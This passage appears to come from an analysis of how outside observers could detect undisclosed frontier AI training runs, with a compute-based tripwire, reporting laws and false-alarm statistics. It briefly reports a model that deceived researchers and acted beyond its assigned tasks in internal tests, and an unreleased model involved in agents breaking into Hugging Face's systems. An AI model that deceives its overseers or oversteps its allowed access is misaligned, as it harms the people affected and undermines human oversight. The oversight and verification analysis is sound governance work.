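Pauses in training can also delay a release. OpenAI held back some reinforcement-learning runs for weeks during the summer, and later paused training of its most capable models again. Training had only recently resumed by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

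Some large models turn out badly. In April 2025, Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models and previewed Behemoth (Reuters, *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*). According to Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, Meta's engineers then struggled to improve Behemoth enough, and its expected release slipped to June and then to "fall or later". Lockwood says that Meta gave up on the model because it performed poorly, but Meta doesn't seem to have confirmed this. AI CERTs, a certification company, found no cancellation notice and says that Meta gave Reuters no update in January 2026, so an observer could still be waiting for a formal end to the project. Behemoth shows that large models can fail, but its training took only about a twentieth of the computation needed for the run trigger, so it doesn't show how often the very largest models fail.

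A developer may also finish a model and decide that it isn't safe enough to release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision but gave no new date.

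GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later and might account for the computation behind GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI developed one from the other. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, might account for most of that computation if both later versions started from the same pre-trained model. The version numbers suggest that the models are closely related, but they are poor evidence of how OpenAI trained them.

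Restricted access complicates the definition of a match. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so the model was not publicly available. Greenblatt's guess for its training computation, around 10²⁷ FLOP, is at the level of the run trigger. Applying the definition strictly would therefore produce an alarm about a model that Anthropic had named and outside customers were using. GPT-6 Astra also went to a limited set of organisations first, but OpenAI promised wider access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A delay that short fits easily within the waiting period.

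A large model can also be useful without being released, because a developer can train smaller models on its outputs. This is called distillation, and the larger model is called the teacher. Meta described Behemoth as a teacher for the two smaller Llama 4 models, so some of Behemoth's computation contributed to models the public received.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a released model had a hidden teacher. The Decoder notes that Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, the expected larger version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus might have been Sonnet's teacher, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model played any part in Sonnet's training. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained these smaller models with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves open whether Astra was their teacher.

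Finally, a company may use a model for research without releasing it. By October 2026, OpenAI's mathematics model had produced 722 manuscripts with 372 families of results. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, that it was working to release the model. None of the launches on OpenAI's list between 22 September and 4 November was identified as this model, and it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a version of it.

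The mathematical work itself took much less computation than a record training run. The Navier–Stokes effort used 10,000 agents (copies of the model working on their own) and cost millions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $10 million would rent about 76,000 H100e for the 88 hours the agents worked. That is a large cluster, but $10 million is less than 1% of the cost of a run at the trigger level.

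Everyday internal use could add up to much more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and that usage at the 90th percentile was $23,000. If 1,000 researchers averaged $10,000 a day, they would use $1 billion worth in 100 days, close to the $1.2 billion cost of the chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The number of researchers and the average are invented, and the computation would cost less than $1 billion because list prices include a profit margin. Even so, a company's own staff could use enough computation to confuse an observer, without any release to account for it.

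### Unreleased and undisclosed models

A model is undisclosed if its developer has not made its existence public. GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model were therefore disclosed when OpenAI announced them, although neither was on sale at the time. The tripwire should not treat such models as secret.

A model that has been announced but not released should not count as secret, mainly because an alarm leads to questioning the owner, and the announcement already contains most of the answer. An announcement can also provide this information before a release does. OpenAI discussed Astra publicly on 7 August, 27 days before the launch, in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Companies would also have one less reason to announce models if announced models still counted as secret.

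An announced internal model can be just as dangerous as an undisclosed one, and outsiders may be equally unable to test it. The remedy is testing by independent experts, because a rule for finding unknown runs adds nothing once the developer has disclosed the model.

An announcement should clear an alarm only if it identifies the developer, roughly when the training took place, and something about its scale. Otherwise a company could account for any amount of computation by mentioning "an internal model" once a year. OpenAI's statements about the mathematics model meet the first two conditions but don't give its training computation, so an observer who had measured a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP still wouldn't know whether it had produced this model. A confidential report to a government wouldn't clear the alarm, because the observer couldn't see it.

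Leaks are harder to classify. 新智元's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成！参数高达10万亿* (August 2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model called Bel with 10 trillion parameters. Even if that number were right, it wouldn't be enough to work out the training computation, because a model may use only some of its parameters at a time (Behemoth uses a seventh). A leak like this could help an observer decide which company to ask, but it shouldn't raise or clear an alarm while it is unconfirmed.

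The closest known case to an undisclosed model became public by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Without the attack, the public might never have known about the model. The case is evidence that capable models can stay private, but not that record-sized training runs do, because nothing suggests that this model's run was close to the record.

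### How informative silence is

Of five advanced OpenAI models that became public knowledge between July and November 2026, only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are clearly on general sale. The other three are GPT-6.1 Astra, the mathematics model and the model in the Hugging Face attack. These examples cover one company in an unusual half-year, and the five models may not come from five separate large runs. They are still enough to show that a missing release is not strong evidence of secrecy.

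Public reports are more common than releases. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* reports that OpenAI also announced an earlier internal model in 2026, when the model solved an 80-year-old geometry problem. Companies like to publicise impressive results. However, we can't use these cases to estimate how often companies disclose their models, because we know about them only through disclosures or leaks.

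The absence of a matching release also doesn't distinguish a secret run from no run, because a site that serves customers produces no new model, however long an observer waits. The invented example below starts with 100 alarms and assumes that the observer matches every release correctly. The last two columns show the results when there is also evidence of a large training run, such as a pattern in the site's power use that is typical of training.

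| Explanation | All alarms | Still unexplained after waiting | Alarms with evidence of training | Still unexplained after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large run | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Run that leads to a release | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Announced but unreleased model | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Undisclosed run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share that are undisclosed | 2% | 3% | 5% | 40% |

Waiting for a matching release barely changes the odds on its own, because most of the remaining alarms come from sites without a large run. Once the observer has good evidence of training, the same wait raises the share of undisclosed runs from 5% to 40%. The absence of a release is therefore much more useful for the run trigger than for the cluster trigger, provided that the observer has measured a run and not just the capacity for one.

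How much an observer can learn from a missing release also depends on who owns the site. A missing release is somewhat surprising from a company that sells access to its best models, but an observer would learn almost nothing from one at a military laboratory, which might never release a model.

### When a release seems to explain the computation

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and match the suspected run to an unrelated release. This is easy to do when a developer releases models often. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI launched seven language models: GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Whenever a suspected OpenAI run ended that autumn, a release soon followed, so the developer and date would nearly always fit. The observer could then test the match only against the estimate of computation, which is uncertain.

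GPT-5 shows how matching a training run to a release could go badly wrong. Suppose an observer had measured an unexplained OpenAI run of 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2025. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the time and that a run of this size would have needed at least 200,000, so it was just about possible. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, the timing roughly fit, and the growth of earlier GPT models suggested that the size did too. The observer would probably have attributed the run to GPT-5 and closed the inquiry.

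Yet GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 would have accounted for less than a tenth of the imagined run, and its release could have concealed a secret run.

Observers can reduce this risk by using each release to explain only one run, and by treating a match as provisional if they are guessing how much computation the model took. Neither precaution works perfectly, because several releases may share one pre-training run, and a developer may have used much of the observed computation on failed attempts at the model it released. Asking the developer how much computation the released model took would help more than waiting longer, because a later release could be just as misleading.

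## What developers must report, and to whom

A government may know about a training run that the public doesn't. The second half of premise 4, that a very large run normally leads to a public report, therefore depends on who receives the report. Here a run is "undisclosed" if the public doesn't know about it, and "unreported" if the developer hasn't told any government either. If a company tells a regulator about a run in confidence, the run is undisclosed but not unreported, and an outside observer can't distinguish it from an unreported run.

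### The order that covered clusters

The United States briefly had a rule that covered both training runs and computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report ongoing and planned training, who held the trained parameters, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

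Until Commerce chose its own thresholds, the first duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The second applied to networked clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. This duty fell on whoever possessed the cluster, so it would have applied even to a company that only rents out its chips. The order also required Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

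Commerce began with a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have notified the department every quarter of runs and clusters planned for the next six months, and answered any questions from it within 30 days. The proposal's definition of training included reinforcement learning. The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster must be in one data centre, so it might have covered one spread across several sites if the links were fast enough.

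These notices would usually have given the government months of warning. But a company that decided on 16 April to start a run immediately would not have had to give notice until 15 July, about 90 days into the run. A 100-day run would have ended before the company's answers were due.

The public would not have seen these reports, because Commerce planned to collect them under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence. The Act prohibits publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Commerce never completed the rule. President Trump rescinded the underlying order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

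### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act is the closest equivalent in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips before a large run, so they often know the likely total compute in advance, and the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so some of this information should become public.

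The EU AI Act mainly concerns models placed on the European market, and it excludes research and development before they are placed there. Its introductory text also excludes models used purely for internal processes, if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that intended to keep a model to itself could therefore argue that it didn't have to report the model to the Commission. That argument would be weaker if the model wrote code for the company's products, but it is unclear exactly which internal uses the Act covers.

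California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model of that size, but it doesn't have to publish a report on the model until deployment. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. California might learn from them that a private model exists, but the law doesn't require developers to state in them how much computation the model took.

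The rule on internal use applies only to large developers, and lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for that category from $100 million to $500 million (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A well-funded start-up with less revenue could therefore train a record-sized model and use it privately without sending the state any summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. It will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. An incident report could reveal a private model, but only after something had gone wrong.

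Both states' laws apply only to developers, as CSIS points out. The owner of a record-sized site who only rents out chips therefore has nothing to report under either law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, but it never became law. Illinois has also passed a frontier-model safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

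### Voluntary federal review and the new bills

The current federal system is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order selects models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, not by the amount of computation used to train them. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The 30-day period also depends on a release date, and a model that a company never plans to release doesn't have one.

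The accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary too, and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor might learn about a secret run, but the run is still unreported if only the developer and its auditor know about it.

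Several bills would go further. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has started training a model above 10²⁶ operations, counting later reinforcement learning towards the total. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that covers decisions about using a model internally. They would also have to register, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill. A developer counts as large only if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. A run at the trigger level would meet the spending condition by itself, but a secretive company with no sales would not meet the revenue condition.

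The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). To use that power on a private model, the Secretary would first have to know that the model exists.

The draft SAFE AI Act deals with that problem most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let a federal agency limit the growth of inputs to model development, which could include computation. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills but criticise the 18-month delay before most of its measures would apply. At the current growth rate, the record for site capacity would double two or three times in that time. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before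 release, so a model that stayed inside the company might never need one.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would not cover private models. It applies only to systems that an operator offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have covered the unreleased model involved in that attack.

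| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training before release | Internal use | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded | Yes, including planned runs | Not separately | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, if the model is for the EU market | Largely excluded | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | No notice of individual runs | Risk summaries from large developers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | No notice of individual runs | Probably similar to California | No |
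| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Review shortly before release | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Covers developers once training starts | Part of the safety framework | No cluster threshold |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Possible limits on inputs | Testing before use | Possibly, through those limits |

One other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would cover sites but not models. It would require yearly reports from AI data centres above 50 MW, and the government would publish everything except confidential business information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). These reports could be more useful to an outside observer than a confidential report on training, because they would help complete the list of known sites.

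### Fixed thresholds and a moving record

The cluster threshold in the 2023 order shows how quickly a fixed number becomes outdated:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100e

Colossus 2 is about 29 times as large as the old threshold, and Epoch AI earlier estimated it at 22 times. The cluster trigger is twice the record, or about 58 times the old threshold.

The conversion assumes 8-bit arithmetic, but the order didn't specify a precision, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* noted at the time. In 16-bit arithmetic the threshold would be about 101,000 H100s. Commerce's later proposal excluded sparsity but still didn't choose between 8 and 16 bits. The owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued that the rule didn't apply. Despite this uncertainty, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence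 Act of 2024* (2024), a bill, reused the same number to define a covered data centre.

A threshold of 50,500 H100e would now cover many sites. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list average about 159 MW of IT power, enough for 187,000 H100e with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, or about 109,000 of the older H100s. Even Huawei's site in Wuhu, at 53,000 H100e, would be just above the threshold.

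The threshold for training runs has also become easier to exceed. In September 2024, Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and said that all or virtually all models in use had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 took about five times that many. Colossus 2 could now reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just over two days, and the European threshold of 10²⁵ in about five and a half hours, using 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization.

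Lawmakers can raise a fixed threshold, but they tend to move slowly. Ansari notes that the European Commission can update its threshold but has no formula for automatic updates. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years and allow only increases. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 25-fold between reviews two years apart. A regulator also could not lower the threshold if a new method produced dangerous models with less computation.

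A trigger set relative to the largest known scale rises automatically as that record grows, and it keeps the number of candidates small. This suits a private observer, who has to investigate every alarm. A regulator can handle many more cases because the companies do the measuring. The Commerce Department expected all new respondents to spend a combined total of about 5,000 hours a year complying with its rule.

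For a law, however, a fixed threshold seems better. A company can calculate whether its own run will exceed 10²⁶ operations, but it can't calculate whether the run will be twice the record if competitors keep their runs secret. Under a relative threshold, a company that announced a huge run would also release others from their duty to report. A fixed threshold also covers large secret runs that are less than twice the record. A run at 1.5 times the record would not set off the run trigger, but it would be far above every threshold in these laws.

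A threshold set in megawatts exempts more computing capacity over time, because chips keep getting more efficient. On current trends, the capacity of a 50 MW site would rise from about 42,000 H100e to 82,000 in two years, and its operator would still have nothing to report under the environmental bill.

### What a government could check

A private observer can often estimate how many chips a site has and how fast they are, but usually has to guess their utilization, how long a training run lasts and how much of the site it uses. A government with the right powers could obtain all of these figures.

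The Defense Production Act allows the US government to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours, chip types and network layout for billing and other business purposes. Ansari judges that these records could feasibly be used for monitoring today. They would show how a site like Colossus 2 divides its capacity between tenants, which outsiders can only infer from rental prices. Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

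Utilization is harder to establish, but an inspector could do more than assume 35%, because H100 chips contain counters that track the operations they perform. Ansari cautions that Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and that the chip's control software can access them, so they offer little protection against an operator who wants to cheat.

Government officials can also compare reports. If a company declared a cluster of a million H100e but no run above 10²⁶ operations, officials could ask what the chips had been doing. They could also interview staff. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include protection for whistleblowers. An employee could tell a government about a run that the developer had never declared.

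Few of these checks are in routine use. Ansari finds that the American, European and British systems all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. Each cloud provider's records cover only its own services, and they leave out companies that train on their own chips, such as Google and Meta. A national law also has limited reach. Commerce's rule would have covered American companies and people, but not a Chinese developer using a site in China.

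Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce could have known about a run for months and been unable to confirm it to an observer who had raised an alarm. A future law could let the regulator publish the size of the largest run reported to it without naming the developer. The run trigger, which is set at twice the largest known run, would then have a much more accurate baseline, at least for runs in countries where developers have to report them.

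## Why a factor of two: false alarms and misses

If the alarm level is twice the record, measurement error alone will rarely set off an alarm, but the observer will miss about half of the sites that are exactly twice the record. Premise 5, that a factor of two exceeds both measurement error and ordinary growth, holds fairly well for sites if the observer's record is up to date. It fails if the record is seven months old, and it probably fails for training runs, which are much harder to measure.

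### The arithmetic for one site

Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Turning that into a false-alarm rate requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. The usual choice for errors that multiply is a lognormal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low, and the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

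σ = ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.26

Suppose a new site is exactly as large as the record. It sets off an alarm only if the observer overestimates it by a factor of two, which is an error of:

ln 2 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 2.6 standard deviations

If the record is exact, the chance of an upward error of a factor of two or more is about 0.4%. If the record has an independent error with the same standard deviation, the combined standard deviation is √2 × 0.26, or about 0.37, and the chance rises to about 3%.

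A site that is truly twice the record has a 50% chance of being missed, because its estimate is as likely to fall below the level as above it. Better measurement would not change this. To catch 90% of such sites, the observer has to lower the level to about 1.43 times the record (2 ÷ 1.4). The false-alarm rate for a site equal to the record then rises from 0.4% to about 9%.

| True size of the site | Chance of alarm at 2 × record, record exact | Chance of alarm at 2 × record, record uncertain | Chance of alarm at 1.43 × record, record exact |
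|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the record | 0.4% | 3% | 9% |
| 1.5 times the record | 14% | 22% | 57% |
| 2 times the record | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 times the record | 94% | 86% | 99.8% |

If the size of the record is also uncertain, the alarm threshold would have to be only 1.24 times the record to catch 90% of sites twice that size, and 28% of record-sized sites would trigger false alarms.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* instead starts with a false-alarm rate of 1% and derives the threshold from it. For the cluster trigger, that method would give a threshold of 1.8 times the record if the record is exact and 2.4 times if it is uncertain. Two is a reasonable round number between them.

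### What the arithmetic assumes

The factor of 1.4 applies to power, but the cluster trigger compares computing capacity. Epoch AI expects 80% of its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value for record sites and 1.5 for others. Those figures give a false-alarm rate of 3.3% for a site equal to the record, so using the power figure for both sites makes little difference to the rate.

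The 3% rate is also correct only if the errors in the two sites' estimates are unrelated. If an observer uses the same formula for both sites and it overestimates both, the errors partly cancel in the comparison, and the true rate would be below 3%.

The lognormal shape is the weakest assumption, because we can't infer much about the largest errors from the range that contains 80% of them. A lognormal describes ordinary scatter in the estimates, but some errors are outright mistakes, as when Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling for another at Fairwater Wisconsin. If such mistakes made one estimate in 50 at least double the true value, the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.4% to 2.4%, and mistakes would cause most of the false alarms. Checking for them would then prevent more false alarms than measuring more precisely.

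The record is also biased upward, because it is the highest of many uncertain estimates. If five sites were the same size and each estimate had the 1.4 error, the highest would typically be about a third too high. The trigger would then be too high as well, and the observer would miss more sites. This probably matters little now, since Colossus 2 is well ahead of the other sites and its owner has published chip counts that cover most of its estimated capacity.

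These rates are for one site measured once. An observer who measures many record-sized sites, or the same site every month, will have more false alarms in total. No other site is currently that large. Abilene, the second largest, has 69% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the chance of measuring it at twice Colossus 2's capacity is about 0.2% even with an uncertain record. Most false alarms from the cluster trigger will therefore come from causes such as an outdated record or a large site that serves customers, rather than from measurement error.

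The run trigger is much less reliable. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 spans a fourfold range, or a factor of two either side of the middle. If we assume that estimates of training runs are within a factor of two 80% of the time, a run equal to the record has a 10% chance of setting off the trigger. If the record is as uncertain as the new estimate, the chance is 18%. Catching 90% of runs at twice an exactly known record would require lowering the trigger level to the record itself, and half of all runs equal to the record would then cause false alarms.

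### How the rule would have done since 2024

Epoch AI's list of record sites can be used to test the cluster trigger on past records. The last two columns below show how many times larger each new record was than the previous record and than the record seven months earlier.

| Date | Site | H100e | Ratio to the previous record | Ratio to the record seven months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 1.3 | – |
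| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 2.0 | – |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Only one step reached a factor of two, when Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e. The company disclosed the type and number of its chips, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, posted about the site on X, so an observer could have closed that inquiry almost at once. Colossus 2 has since taken the record, but did not double it in one step.

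An observer with a seven-month-old record would have done much worse. Four of the last six records in the table would have set off the trigger, all of them at publicly known sites. In March 2026, for example, the observer would have compared New Carlisle's 690,000 H100e with the 300,000 the same site had in August 2025. Ordinary growth would have caused the alarm, even without measurement error.

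Against a record three months old, none of those six would have reached a factor of two. It therefore seems sensible for the rule to require that the record be updated at least every three months. Errors in dates matter as well as errors in sizes, because Epoch AI expects its opening dates for record sites to be off by up to three months, and at the present rate capacity grows by a factor of about 1.35 in that time.

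The test is less sensitive to gaps in the list of records. Epoch AI thinks at least one record is probably missing. If an observer had overlooked any one of the records from June 2025 to March 2026, the next record would still have been less than double the last one the observer knew about.

But this history can only test for false alarms, since it contains no known case of an undisclosed run for the rule to catch. It also uses estimates that Epoch AI has had time to correct. An observer at the time would have had rougher figures and possibly more alarms.

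The next alarm may come from a site already on the list, and whether it does could depend on a delay at a different site. In its June data, Epoch AI projected that the Goodnight site would reach 2 million H100e at the start of October 2027, and that QTS Cedar Rapids, built by a data-centre company, would reach 3.5 million six weeks later. If both are on time, Goodnight will raise the trigger to 4 million and Cedar Rapids won't reach it. If Goodnight is two months late, the record will still be Colossus 2's 1,475,000, and Cedar Rapids will cause an alarm because it will be 2.4 times as large.

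Epoch AI's June data don't identify the owner or user of the chips at Cedar Rapids, so an alarm there would raise a real question, even though anyone who had followed the site's construction would have expected its size. An observer should record public plans as well as operating capacity, and treat growth that matches a published plan as weaker evidence of a secret project. For example, Epoch AI's early projection for Colossus 2 was nearly four times the record at the time, so anyone who had read it could have explained the growth that followed. But a plan explains only a site's size, and a developer could still train a private model there.

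### How likely a secret run is after an alarm

The probability that an alarm is false depends on both the false-alarm rate and how common secret runs are, and nobody knows how common they are. *Additional research for Plan A*, a LessWrong post about the AI 2040 scenario, reports that members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. So it makes sense to calculate this probability twice, once assuming secret runs are rare and once assuming they are common.

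All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer doesn't know the purpose of 1,000 large sites. The cluster trigger goes off at 50% of the sites with an undisclosed run and 5% of the others. The 5% covers every innocent cause, including outdated records and capacity for customers.

- **Low prior:** An undisclosed run is under way at 1% of the sites, or 10. The trigger goes off at 5 of these and at about 50 of the other 990. After an alarm, the probability of a secret run is 5 in 55, or 9%.
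- **High prior:** An undisclosed run is under way at 20% of the sites, or 200. The trigger goes off at 100 of these and at 40 of the other 800. After an alarm, the probability is 100 in 140, or 71%.

Suppose an observer also looks for a second, independent piece of evidence, such as a training rhythm in the power supply, and would find it in 70% of the alarms that involve a secret run and 10% of the false alarms.

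| Probability of an undisclosed run | Low prior | High prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1% | 20% |
| After no alarm | 0.5% | 12% |
| After an alarm | 9% | 71% |
| After an alarm and independent evidence of training | 41% | 95% |

Two observers with different priors can reasonably disagree about what the same alarm means. The alarm multiplies the odds of an undisclosed run or cluster by ten for both of them, but the one with the low prior should still expect an innocent explanation. The absence of an alarm is less informative, and only about halves the probability.

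The 50% figure overstates how well the rule detects secret runs, because it is the detection rate for a site at exactly twice the record, and a developer can double the record for training runs at a much smaller site. If only a tenth of secret runs took place at sites large enough to be caught half the time, and the rule missed the rest, the detection rate would be 5%. The false-alarm rate in this example is also 5%, so an alarm would be equally likely whether or not a secret run was under way.

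### When two measurements count as two

A second estimate greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose an observer averages two independent estimates of a site, each with the 1.4 error, and compares the result with a record that is known exactly. Flagging sites above 1.58 times the record would then catch 90% of those at twice the record, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. With only one estimate, the false-alarm rate would be 9% for the same detection rate.

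Averaging two estimates loses most of its benefit if they share a source of error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging lowers the false-alarm rate only from 9% to about 7%. An observer therefore has to consider what could make both estimates wrong at once.

Estimates from photographs and permits are partly independent. Miscounting the cooling units, for example, doesn't affect an estimate based on generators or substations. But engineers size all three for the same planned load, so if the owner has filled only half of the building with chips, every estimate will be too high.

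Energy records can reveal a half-empty building because a meter measures the power the site draws. They are good independent evidence of power, but not of computing capacity if the observer uses the same assumption about chips to convert both the metered power and the cooling power into capacity. If that assumption were wrong, as it easily could be at Horinger, even a perfectly accurate meter reading would appear to confirm the wrong capacity estimate.

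**Chip data** are often not independent of site estimates. Epoch AI's site estimates usually draw on its ownership data, and for xAI the ownership data also draw on site estimates, so agreement between a site's estimated capacity and its owner's estimated holdings may only reflect a shared assumption. A company's own chip count is much better evidence. For example, the counts in SpaceXAI's filing didn't come from Epoch AI's sales model, so comparing them with the cooling equipment is an independent check.

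Photographs, meters and chip sales would measure only capacity or electricity use even if they were independent and agreed perfectly. To show that the chips were working on one training run, the observer needs other evidence, such as an employee's account or power readings taken often enough to show the repeating pattern of training.

Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proposal for treaties. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including chip security features, network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues count satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to these layers, although they make up most of the evidence an outsider has.

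### Other ways to set the trigger

**A trigger relative to the trend** would compare a new site with the size that past growth predicts, so an out-of-date list of known sites would not set it off alone. Today it would give almost the same threshold as the existing rule, because Epoch AI's fitted trend reaches about 1.46 million H100e at the start of December 2026, very close to Colossus 2's capacity.

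A trigger set at twice the trend would soon diverge from one set at twice the record. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but the trend keeps rising. By July 2027 the trend would reach 2.9 million H100e, which would put the trigger at 5.8 million, four times Colossus 2's present size. A site three times as large as any other would not set off that trigger. The growth rate is also uncertain, and after one year, projections from the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range (2.3 and 5.1 times a year) would differ by more than a factor of two. The record is better for setting the trigger, and the trend is probably most useful for judging whether an alarm is surprising.

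**A fixed period** would be simpler. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers a "frontier-connected" threshold for regulators, which uses the largest model at the start of a three-month period as the reference for the whole period. Everyone then knows which record applies, and it is never more than three months out of date. The threshold is much lower than the tripwire's. It covers any model within a set distance of the largest, and the narrowest version considered starts at about a third of the largest model's computation. That suits a regulator who receives reports from developers, but an outside observer would have to investigate nearly every flagship model, so the fixed period is the useful part to borrow.

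**A trigger on a company's total capacity** would catch a developer that spreads a run over many sites or rents extra chips, as long as the total grew enough. At the end of 2025 the largest estimated total was OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, so the trigger would have been set at about 3.5 million. Forecasts imply that OpenAI will have about 7 million by the end of 2026, so ordinary growth would set it off during 2026 unless the observer kept updating the largest known total. Frequent updates are hard, though, because the best evidence of a company's total is an occasional disclosure.

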